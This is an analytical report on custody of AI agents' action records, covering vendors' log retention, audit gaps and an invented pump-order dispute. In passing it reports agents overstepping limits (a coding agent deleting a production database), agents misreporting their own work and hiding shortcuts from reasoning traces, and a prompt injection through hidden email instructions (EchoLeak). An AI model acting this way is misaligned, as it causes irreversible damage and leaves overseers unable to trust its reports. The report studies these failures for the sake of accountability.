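# Who should hold the authoritative record of what an AI agent did

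## AI agents, their records and the parties who could keep them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting through tools such as browsers, databases, email or payment services. For example, an agent with access to a purchasing system can buy a pump that a chatbot could only recommend. EU law has no separate definition of AI agents, but the EU's AI Act applies to them through its general rules for AI systems and models. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* uses a working description of agents as systems that take in input from their environment and then execute actions that may affect it.

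While an agent runs, the software around it usually stores an account of what it received, did and caused, called the action record. If someone later disputes a purchase or a deletion, the action record is the main way to find out what happened. But there is rarely just one. Several companies each hold a part, the parts can conflict, and each company may have a financial interest in the outcome. The authoritative record is the version that the parties, an investigator or a court will rely on when versions differ. Custody of it means actual control, including the power to read, copy, withhold or delete it. Whoever sets up an agent chooses who has custody, often without noticing.

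### How one task leaves several records

A language model produces text, and other software must act on that text to place an order or delete a file. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the steps. The deployer's software sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model returns a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a product code and a quantity. The deployer's software carries out the request, perhaps by calling another company's system, and sends the result back to the model. The model then produces either another request or a final answer.

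Each stage has its own capture point, the place where software first writes an event down, and none of the resulting logs covers the whole route. The model service can log its input and output text. The deployer's software can log the request, the operation it ran and the response it got. The outside tool, such as a bank's payment system, has a log of the call it received and what followed.

When the deployer's software runs a tool, the only result in the vendor's log is the one that software passed back. If the software returns "order accepted" after a failed order, the vendor's log will also contain "order accepted". For tools that the vendor runs on its own servers, which at Anthropic include web search and code execution, the vendor records the operation directly and the deployer depends on the vendor's version. According to Anthropic, though, the vast majority of tool traffic goes to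 tools that customers define and run themselves.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split from the side of the people an agent affects. An outsider can observe the harmful action but not the account behind it. The vendor has logs for every account but sees only what crosses its API (the connection through which customers' software reaches the model), so it cannot tell which session caused the harm. The paper's example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. No one knew whose agents were responsible until the two investigations connected. If an operator runs a model entirely on its own machines, there is no vendor log to search.

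### The parties

The vendor is the company that supplies the agent or the model behind it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own business. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the AI Act, defines similar terms. A "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A company that builds an agent for its own use on someone else's model can therefore be both provider and deployer.

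The user gives the agent its instructions and may be the deployer's employee or customer, or a private person at home. The tool operator runs the outside service that the agent calls. It supplies neither the model nor the instructions, but it is often not neutral in a dispute over a purchase, because it is the other side. A third-party custodian keeps the record, or proof of its contents, and is neither the vendor nor the deployer.

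Real incidents can involve two vendors. Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, said that a coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups on 24 April 2026 with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS was the deployer, Railway the tool operator, Cursor the agent vendor and Anthropic the model vendor.

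### An invented case: the pump order

In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler of heating equipment uses a purchasing agent that runs on a vendor's hosted model. A buyer at the wholesaler tells the agent to restock a pump that costs 50 euros. The wholesaler needs 400, but the supplier's system books an order for 4,000, and the supplier ships them. In its closing message to the buyer, the agent gave the quantity as 400. Nobody wants to pay for the 3,600 extra pumps, which cost 180,000 euros.

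The extra zero could have entered at four points:

1. The wholesaler's stock system passed the wrong figure to the model.
2. The model received 400 and requested 4,000.
3. The wholesaler's software changed a correct request on its way out, for instance by treating 400 single pumps as 400 boxes of ten.
4. The supplier's system received 400 and booked 4,000.

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks | Version that suits it |
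|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The text the model received, its reasoning and the request it produced | What the wholesaler's software did with the request; what reached the supplier | The model's request matched the wholesaler's own data |
| Wholesaler | Stock figures, the buyer's instruction, its software's log, the order as sent | The model's full reasoning; how the supplier's system handled the order | The model added the zero, or the supplier should have queried so large an order |
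| Supplier | The order as it arrived and the confirmation it returned | Everything before the order arrived | A valid order for 4,000 came from the wholesaler's account |

An investigator would find where the extra zero was added by comparing the quantity at successive points. If the model requested 400 and the order reached the supplier as 4,000, the fault lies in the wholesaler's software. That comparison needs records from more than one company, unless everyone trusts the wholesaler's account of both the request and the order. The dispute can be hard to settle even if nobody forges anything, because each company can produce a genuine record that starts or stops at a point that suits it.

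### Logs, reasoning traces and the agent's own account

Three kinds of text get called "the record" of what an agent did, and they differ a great deal as evidence.

A software log is a list of events written as they happen by ordinary program code, not by the model. It records the time, the tool, the arguments and the response. A log can still have errors and gaps, and if the agent has permission to edit its own log files, having program code write them loses most of its advantage.

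A reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a task before it acts. It might help explain how 400 became 4,000, but it is not evidence of an act, since a model can write "I will order 400" and then request something else. Deployers often cannot read the trace. Anthropic gives customers at most a summary, along with an encrypted copy of the full trace that the customer's software sends back unchanged in later turns. OpenAI's customers pay for reasoning tokens, the units of text in the trace, but cannot see them through the API, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*. If the wholesaler used either vendor's model, it would have to ask that vendor for a readable copy of the full trace.

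The agent's own account is anything it generates afterwards about what it did, such as a closing summary or an answer to a later question. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* quoted a famous example from the PocketOS case, a reply to Crane in which the agent stated that it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only a staging volume (storage for a test environment) and that it had not read Railway's documentation. Headlines presented this as a confession. A log of the agent's tool calls could help to check whether it had opened the documentation, but could not confirm that it had guessed. The model generated the explanation only after the database was gone.

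Researchers have compared many of these accounts with the underlying logs and found the accounts unreliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review and asked them to report how they had scoped the work. The files fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so their length did not prevent a full review. The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, its final response was misleading because it either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files.

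That was a constructed test, but the problem also appears in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports that agents had written for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Users notice the problem as well. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, counted 679 cases in which an agent misrepresented its own actions.

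Even an accurate summary leaves out most of what happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the agent's closing report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and a summary has to be shorter than the log. More important for disputes, the paper also found that the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the actions. In the pump case, that tendency would produce a message about 400 pumps because 400 was the intended number. This is only suggestive, because the paper compared types of action, such as reading or writing a file, and not quantities. All of these measurements except the count of user complaints come from coding agents, and purchasing agents could be better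 or worse.

Logs have been more reliable so far. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that the evaluation organisation METR updates as it finds new cases, includes 25 incidents with both overreach and deception by the agent. No agent in the listed incidents took effective steps to erase evidence from its transcripts or other logs. However, an agent that did erase its traces effectively would be less likely to end up on the list.

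The closing message in the pump case is poor evidence of what the agent ordered, but it is still good evidence of what the buyer read, which bears on whether the buyer should have caught the mistake. It belongs in the file, labeled as a closing message.

### What "authoritative" can mean

A record can be called authoritative because it is the most complete, because it is the hardest to alter, or because law or contract makes it decisive, and these may be different records. In the pump case, the wholesaler probably has the fullest record, since its software sat between the model and the supplier. The record that is hardest to alter might be, for example, a copy that the wholesaler lodged with an outside custodian on the day of the order. The supply agreement could make the supplier's order confirmation decisive, however little it contains.

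*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a constructed example of the contractual kind, although the rule there is a firm's internal policy. The firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, and the mail gateway's log confirms delivery. But the policy requires a formal permission from a separate authorisation server, and that server's log contains none. If the server's log is complete, it shows that the email was not approved as the policy requires, even if the agent's log is accurate, because the policy makes the server's log decisive.

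Zhao and colleagues recommend fixing four things before anyone reads a record: the policy, the actions and period in question, which records would settle the claim and who writes each, and the rule for deciding. This is sensible because which record is authoritative depends on the question. The supplier's log is the main evidence of whether a valid order for 4,000 reached the supplier, but it is useless for determining whether the model introduced the zero.

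### Tests for judging custody

Seven tests are enough to compare one custodian with another: completeness, independence, tamper-evidence, privacy, access, cost and value as evidence.

A record is complete if it contains every relevant event. Zhao and colleagues separate completeness from integrity, which means that nobody has changed the entries, because no field in a log can reveal an event that nobody wrote down. The remedy is to compare the log with a second record that every action has to reach and that the agent does not write. This could be the mail gateway's log for emails, and it is the supplier's order book for pumps.

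Whether a record is independent depends on who wrote it and who could change it. A custodian with 180,000 euros at stake is not independent, however honest its staff, and one with no stake of its own may still rely on fees from a company that has one.

Tamper-evidence means that later changes to a record can be detected, though not prevented. This is usually done with hashes, short codes that software computes from data and that change if the data change. Hashes don't detect mistakes in the original entry, so if the wholesaler's software logged the wrong quantity, the hash will still match.

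Privacy and access conflict. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes setting access by role: an auditor would see policy versions and overrides, while an affected person would see only the action that involved them, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the available remedy. Access also depends on whether the party who needs the record can get it in time and read it. The wholesaler cannot read the encrypted reasoning that passes through its own software.

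Spending on records should depend on what is at stake. In *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, Neely (2026) argues that a chat log is enough for an agent that drafts summaries or books meetings, but that proper records are needed once an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer. By that standard, the pump order clearly needs proper records.

Value as evidence is the weight that an investigator or a court would give the record. It depends on most of the other tests, but somebody must also be able to explain how the system produced the record and show that it was working properly that day. An outside custodian with a full copy of the wholesaler's data might do well on this test and on independence but badly on privacy, because the copy would include the prices the wholesaler pays each supplier.

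## Deciding what the record must contain

If a company deletes its copy of a log entry, another company may still have one, but nobody can later supply an entry that no software wrote. Whoever sets up an agent therefore has to choose what to record before any dispute exists, without knowing what it will be about.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose deciding what to record by listing the possible causes of a harmful event, then identifying the information that would distinguish them. They adapted this method from fields such as aviation, where investigators classify human errors and the conditions behind them.

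### Causes and the information that reveals them

The method uses three kinds of cause. System factors come from how companies built the agent. They include the training data, training methods, system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every task) and scaffolding (the code that carries text and tool calls between the model and everything else). Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a vague instruction, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden commands. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent noticed, interpreted or weighed its inputs, or carried out its plan. The term "cognitive" covers visible faults in behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

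A system factor, a contextual factor or a cognitive error could have turned the order for 400 pumps into one for 4,000. The scaffolding might treat single pumps as boxes of ten, which is a system factor. The stock system might contain a wrong figure, or the supplier's booking system might have a fault, both of which are contextual factors. The model might receive the figure 400 and request 4,000, which is a cognitive error.

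To tell these apart, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools. Ezell and colleagues match each item to the causes it can help to identify:

| Category | Information | Kinds of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompt | System |
| Activity logs | User's instructions; outside content such as web pages | Contextual |
| Activity logs | Logs of scaffolding components | System |
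| Activity logs | Reasoning traces; the model's responses and actions; times and identifiers | All three |
| System documentation and access | Documentation, change logs, code and other artifacts | System |
| System documentation and access | Version and settings; access to the model for reruns | All three |
| Tool information | Identity, version, permissions, instructions, stored data, state and errors | Contextual |

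The rows need to be read together. The user's instructions count only towards contextual causes, but nobody can conclude that the model misread "400" without the text in which it appeared.

The documentation rows are easy to neglect because they don't concern any particular action. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI update in April 2025 that made the GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have caused the problem in combination. A complete set of conversation logs would have shown the flattery but not the changes behind it. Vendors and deployers therefore need a change log for each version of the model and of the scaffolding.

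The model's version and settings matter mainly for reruns. An investigator who wants to repeat the pump task needs the same model, the same inputs and the same temperature, a setting that controls how much the output varies. A rerun could show how often the model turns 400 into 4,000, but it could not establish that the model did so in the original run.

Besides the list of tool calls, investigators may need to know the state of the tool before and after the agent used it (such as the contents of a shopping cart), the errors it returned and whose credentials the agent used. Activity logs don't capture all of this. For example, if an agent works through a browser and its log consists of screenshots, the log may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

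### What outsiders could learn about EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it.

Ezell and colleagues tried to explain the failure using the public advisories. They established that Copilot's scaffolding had neither filtered out the malicious input nor blocked the harmful output, and that the attack arrived through an inbox Copilot could read. They couldn't determine why the model complied. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway, and each failure would need a different fix.

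To choose between them, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning trace. To judge the repair, the investigator would also need the documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences. Microsoft had not published any of this. The case is good evidence that public information is insufficient, but it doesn't prove that the proposed list is sufficient, because nobody tried the method with Microsoft's internal records.

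Logs contain personal and confidential data, so they shouldn't be published in full. Under the proposal, ordinary incident reports would contain redacted logs, the exact model version and a description of the tools, while developers and deployers would keep the complete material for investigators who ask for it.

### Five conditions for a usable record

A long list of items can still produce a poor record if the entries are thin. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the verdict that an auditor has to reach and derive five conditions, which they call dimensions of auditability:

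1. Action recoverability: the record includes every action that matters, in enough detail to reconstruct it.
2. Lifecycle coverage: it includes the phases around the action, such as blocked attempts, retries, approvals and handovers between agents.
3. Policy checkability: it contains the facts needed to decide whether the action followed a given rule.
4. Responsibility attribution: it connects the action to the tool, the agent and the person who started the task.
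5. Evidence integrity: it has protection against undetected changes, which the paper grades from none at all to digital signatures.

The paper uses two measures for the first condition. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Fidelity is the average share of necessary fields recorded for the actions that appear. Suppose the purchasing agent makes five tool calls, and each entry should contain a time, a tool name, the arguments, the response and the caller. A log with only the time and tool name of each call has 100% coverage and 40% fidelity. The missing arguments include the quantity, which the parties dispute. Recording the quantity without the unit would still be inadequate, because "400" could mean pumps or boxes of ten.

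Recording an action's full lifecycle can change how an auditor interprets it. In the paper's example, an agent queries customer records and sends an email. The log includes both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the first version of the email, that the agent tried again with different wording, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those entries, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the policy.

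Nian and colleagues leave each deployment to set its own pass marks for the scores and give no guidance on how. Averaging the scores also gives a missing quantity the same weight as a missing version number. Nian and colleagues don't formally prove that five conditions are enough. The scheme still works well as a checklist, without any scores.

### Why one missing field can make a rule uncheckable

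Suppose the wholesaler requires a manager's approval for any order above 50,000 euros. The agent ordered 4,000 pumps at 50 euros each, for a total of 200,000 euros. The log has the time, product, quantity and price, but no field for approvals.

The log is the same whether a manager approved the order in a separate window or nobody approved it. Nobody can therefore tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule, even with many more entries of the same type.

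Nian and colleagues state as a proposition that every rule has required fields, and that if one of them is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, the result is "undecidable", a third outcome besides "comply" and "violate". The proof is short because the paper defines a decidable rule as one whose required fields are all in the record. In practice, the gap matters only for some orders. For example, the intended order for 400 pumps, worth 20,000 euros, would have needed no approval, and the log would have been enough to show that.

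An approval field helps only if the software always fills it in, writing "none" when nobody approved the order. Otherwise an empty field could also mean that the software failed to record an approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may be necessary, and treat the ambiguity as an open problem. The field should also include what the approver saw, so that a reader can tell if a manager approved an order for 400 pumps but the agent ordered 4,000.

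Another system's log can sometimes supply the missing information, as the authorisation server's log did in Zhao and colleagues' example of the outgoing email. If no system recorded the approval and it left no other trace, later analysis cannot recover it. The proposition also covers only rules that a machine can check from recorded fields, such as "Orders above 50,000 euros need approval". Checking a rule like "the agent should order sensible quantities" needs human judgment even with a perfect log.

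Public descriptions of agents cover actions much better than approvals. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources. Of these, 40 clearly showed access to tools and 37 clearly showed execution traces, but only six made clear where a person or policy could stop an action before it took effect. The sample favoured detailed sources, and companies may have controls they don't describe, so the counts measure only what the sources disclosed.

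### What the scan of open-source agents found

Nian and colleagues looked for evidence of the problem in agents' source code using Agent Audit, their own program, which flags security weaknesses without running the code. An archived scan of six open-source projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) produced 617 findings, of which the tool rated 269 critical. About 64% concerned tool functions that accept unchecked input from the model, which an attacker could exploit to run commands or extract data.

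None of these findings measures what the projects record. The paper argues indirectly that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is partly right, because an agent that can run arbitrary commands may be able to alter its own log. But a tool can also accept a dangerous command and log it accurately, which gives the investigator the record they need.

The total of 617 findings deserves caution because only 134 were in the tool's highest confidence tier. A later version of the tool produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and automatic triage classed 615 as likely false alarms. Most of those flagged privileges that OpenClaw grants its extensions on purpose, so the false-alarm rate may be different for the six projects. The scan of those six is reasonable evidence that widely known agent code has security gaps, but it can't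 show how often agents lack an approval field, and it covers no commercial systems.

### Recovering responsibility when the logs are gone

Agents' outputs often end up in emails, reports and ticketing systems that strip out the information about where the text came from. Nian and colleagues tested whether an auditor could still work out which agent wrote what. Their method, implicit execution tracing, slightly shifts each agent's choice of words during generation, in a statistical pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can scan the finished text for these patterns and mark where each agent's contribution begins and ends.

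The experiments used groups of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. The recovered segments overlapped with the true ones by 0.81 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. In a stress test that removed every agent identifier, the method attributed only 21.5% to 24.5% of tokens correctly, though the comparison methods reached at most 4.2%.

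Even when a log is missing, some responsibility can still be traced if somebody planted the signal beforehand and kept the keys. The method identifies who wrote a text, but it does not recover tool calls, their arguments or approvals, and it cannot check whether a rule was followed or repair an altered record. The tests also did not include an attacker trying to remove the signal. In the pump case, the method might confirm that the purchasing agent wrote the closing message about 400 pumps, which nobody disputes, but it would not reveal the quantity in the order. It would be more useful where several agents draft a contract together and one inserts a false figure.

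### How far to trust a reasoning trace

The reasoning trace bears on all three kinds of cause, and it is sometimes the most valuable item on the list. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's trace plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. But they also warn that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

Training can widen that mismatch. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. They concern shortcuts, which are ways to earn a good score without doing the task as intended. Over the run, the language of shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26%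 more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

A comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning showed no decline in mentions, so the pressure is the likely cause. The run with the pressure was small and produced no production model, so its percentages don't transfer to a purchasing agent, but they do show the direction of the risk. An investigator who relied on traces from the end of that run would have missed more than a third of the shortcuts. Even at the start, the traces omitted about one in nine.

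Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini models generally control it better than OpenAI's. Newer models may write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. If that is right, even a complete trace would omit part of the reasoning.

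A trace is still worth keeping as a source of leads. If a pack size of ten appears in the pump agent's trace, the investigator knows to check the unit conversion in the scaffolding's log. The conversion could still be at fault even if the trace contains no reference to pack sizes. The vendor should also document whether training rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning, because a deployer has no practical way to discover this from the trace.

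### Who can see what in the pump order

The table lists what someone investigating the pump order would want. "Yes" means that the party can see the item in full if the software captures it, but doesn't guarantee that anyone stored it.

| Item | Capture point | Vendor | Wholesaler | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's instruction | Wholesaler's software | As passed to the model | Yes | No |
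| Stock figure given to the model | Wholesaler's software and model service | Yes | Yes | No |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Wholesaler's software and model service | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full reasoning trace | Model service | Yes | At most a summary | No |
| Model's request, with quantity and unit | Model service and wholesaler's software | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approval: who, when and for what quantity | Wholesaler's approval system | No | Yes | No |
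| Order as sent, after any unit conversion | Wholesaler's software | No | Yes | No |
| Order as it arrived | Supplier's system | No | No | Yes |
| Quantity booked | Supplier's system | No | As confirmed | Yes |
| Exact model version and settings | Model service | Yes | In part | No |
| Model's training and change history | Vendor's development records | Yes | Published parts | Published parts |
| Change history of the wholesaler's software | Wholesaler's code archive | No | Yes | No |
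| Supplier's units and pack sizes on that day | Supplier's product data | If included in the prompt | As published | Yes |

No party sees all thirteen items in full. The wholesaler sees the most, with seven, compared with six for the vendor and three for the supplier. It also has both the model's request and the order as sent, so it can detect a fault in its own unit conversion without outside help.

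Only three items are fully visible to two parties, in each case the wholesaler and the vendor, so either company's copy can expose an error or alteration in the other's. The approval can't be checked this way, because only the wholesaler writes it and may have reason to want it changed. For the wholesaler and the supplier, the useful comparison is between the order as sent and the order as received. The wholesaler can make part of that comparison before anything ships if it requires the supplier's confirmation to repeat the quantity and unit, and has its software stop any order where they differ from the model's request.

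## Leaving the record with the vendor

Leaving the record with the vendor takes almost no work from the deployer, because the material already passes through the model service. But vendors delete much of it within about a month, and customers can retrieve only part of what remains.

### What three vendors store

How long a vendor keeps a record depends more on the service than on the company. The default retention periods below come from Anthropic's *API and data retention*, from an OpenAI developer guide and help page, and from Microsoft.

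| Service | Record | Default period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Prompts and responses | Not kept, except 30 days for the Fable and Mythos models |
| Anthropic Managed Agents | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic's Cowork and Claude Code on users' machines (Enterprise plan) | Session transcripts | 6 years |
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
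| OpenAI API, agents endpoint | Stored state of the agent's work | Until deleted |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Compliance logs | 30 days |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Audit log | 180 days, or one year with a premium licence |

The wholesaler's own software calls a hosted model, so the ordinary API rows apply. The vendor would keep its copy of the pump order for about a month, unless the two have agreed that the vendor stores nothing. Anthropic can keep content for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it, but a pump order is unlikely to trigger them.

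The compliance logs for ChatGPT Enterprise cover the activity of agents. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, the documentation for a tool that copies these logs into customers' databases, lists separate logs for custom agents and for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI describes the logs as immutable and append-only, and tells customers who want to keep them for longer than 30 days to download them continuously.

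Microsoft automatically logs Copilot activity for any organisation that has auditing switched on, though it charges by usage for logs of other companies' AI applications. But SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that Copilot events silently disappear from a customer's security monitoring if nobody has subscribed to one specific feed.

### What customers can't retrieve

Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes the company's agent transcripts in unusual detail. Enterprise customers can retrieve the user's prompts, the model's replies, the tool calls and the text the tools returned. For sessions on users' machines, each reply also includes the name of the model that produced it. Anthropic assembles these local transcripts from the requests that reach its servers, without installing anything on the user's computer, so they show what the user asked and what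 the model returned, but "not what occurred on the device".

The transcripts never include the reasoning trace or tool definitions, and for local sessions a marker replaces the system prompt. Anthropic also cuts each tool input and text result at 10,000 bytes unless the customer asks for more. A stock list with 50 characters per line would be cut after about 200 lines, so if the pump were on line 300, the transcript would not show it.

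Anthropic labels a missing message "not captured" both when it has no content for the message and when it withholds the content from customers under its own policies, so a customer can't tell from the label whether a copy exists. An empty approval field is ambiguous in the same way.

Recording starts only when the customer switches on the compliance service, according to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, and Anthropic doesn't fill in earlier activity. The service doesn't return prompts or responses from software that calls the model with an API key, so it can't provide the purchasing agent's. Exported lists come without a total count or checksum (a code for detecting changed or missing data), so customers have to prove for themselves that an export was complete. Anthropic advises them to log how many records they exported and to store a hash of each one.

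### Why a vendor might still be the best custodian

The vendor can distinguish what its model produced from what somebody later attributed to it. When a customer's software resends earlier parts of a conversation, Anthropic tries to match the model's supposed replies to the ones it captured, and labels any that it can't match. If the wholesaler rewrote the history to show the model proposing 4,000 pumps, Anthropic would probably label the false reply. The wholesaler's own log has no comparable check.

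Another reason to leave the record with the vendor is that the vendor's copy is partly out of the deployer's reach. However, customers can delete Managed Agents transcripts, and if they remove a Slack channel in which Anthropic's Claude Tag agent worked, Anthropic deletes the transcripts from that channel too. OpenAI keeps internal audit and security logs that customers can't delete through its compliance service, but they can't use that service to read them either.

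Vendors also argue that they need records to detect attacks. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for requiring 30-day retention on its most capable models: some sophisticated attacks span several requests, so a vendor that discards each request may miss the pattern. OpenAI's head of product policy gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

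OpenAI responded differently to the same problem. It was testing a system that looks for patterns across interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, while the data stay on the customer's infrastructure or are encrypted with keys the customer controls. If this works, detecting misuse becomes a much weaker reason for the vendor to hold the record. But the signal would be little help in an ordinary dispute, because it wouldn't include details such as the quantity in a pump order.

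A smaller advantage is that the vendor has more staff and storage for keeping records. A small wholesaler may struggle to keep six years of transcripts in good order, but leaving them with the vendor doesn't help if the service deletes them after 30 days.

However, the vendor may be a defendant, it sets the terms of access to the record, and it often can't see what happened in the deployer's systems. Documented cases test most of these points.

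### The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud email

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email held in Microsoft's cloud. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the tokens that identify a logged-in user. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and outside experts, counted 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts among the victims. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

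The State Department, not Microsoft, detected this on 15 June. The next day, the department received alerts from a rule its staff had written for a log of mailbox access. Microsoft supplied that log only with a premium licence, which the department happened to have bought, so a customer on a cheaper plan could not have written the same rule.

After the department raised the alarm, Microsoft used its central position to identify 21 more affected organisations. The Board concluded that only Microsoft could have found most of the victims. This is good evidence that a vendor can compare incidents across customers.

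Microsoft's records of its own systems were much poorer. It had no logs to show how or when the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it published a post saying the key had probably leaked through a file saved during a system crash. Microsoft realised soon afterwards that it had found no such file, but didn't correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Customers had no logs of their own to check the explanation against.

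The Board recommended that cloud providers give customers logs of all access to their business data, including the provider's own access, at no extra charge and for at least six months. Some of this has happened. Microsoft began extending its standard log retention from 90 to 180 days in October 2023. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that every federal agency using Microsoft's audit service would get the expanded logs, regardless of licence. Premium customers still get a longer record, with one year by default and the option to extend it to ten. Among AI vendors, Anthropic now lists its own employees' access to customer data as an event in its activity log.

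### The gap in Copilot's audit log

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file without leaving an audit entry, a fault he describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Normally, when a user asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log shows that Copilot opened it on the user's behalf. The entry was missing if the user asked Copilot not to link to the file. An employee could therefore read confidential files through Copilot before leaving for a competitor, and the log would not show it.

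It could also happen by accident, which is how Korman found it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the fault a little more narrowly, as information missing from the audit events for files stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's document service. In both accounts, the log didn't identify the file. A customer couldn't have found the access among the user's ordinary file accesses either, because Copilot's reading isn't recorded as one.

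Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August. It told Korman on 14 August that it had no plans to inform customers. It also declined to give the flaw an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, saying first that customers didn't need to do anything and then that the flaw was not "critical". The Cyber Safety Review Board had recommended 17 months earlier that cloud providers use the catalogue for all vulnerabilities, including those that require no action from customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year before him.

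Customers had an incomplete record, and the company knew about the gap but chose not to tell them. A hash of the log would not have helped, because nobody had forged or deleted anything. In a lawsuit about events before the fix, a customer relying on the log could have argued in good faith that something never happened when it had happened but was not logged.

### Chat logs in lawsuits against OpenAI

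OpenAI has repeatedly been a defendant in cases where the central evidence was on its own servers. A carmaker such as Tesla is in a similar position when it holds the data from a crash. The OpenAI cases concern a chatbot, not an agent, but the conflict of interest is the same.

Fortune (2025) reported that the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself, filed a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT intensified his delusions. The complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding the complete chat history and citing a separate confidentiality agreement, according to Particle's *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*. This is one side's allegation, and OpenAI could have legitimate privacy reasons for not handing over another person's conversations. Still, the heirs had to argue their case without material that OpenAI could read.

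A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had used a chat history in its own defence. In a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, it argued that a "full reading" of his chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) adds that OpenAI counted more than 100 times the chatbot had directed him to seek help. The two cases show why a claimant would want a right of access that doesn't depend on the vendor's judgment. They don't prove that OpenAI releases logs only when the logs help it, since the claimants are different and the privacy questions may be too.

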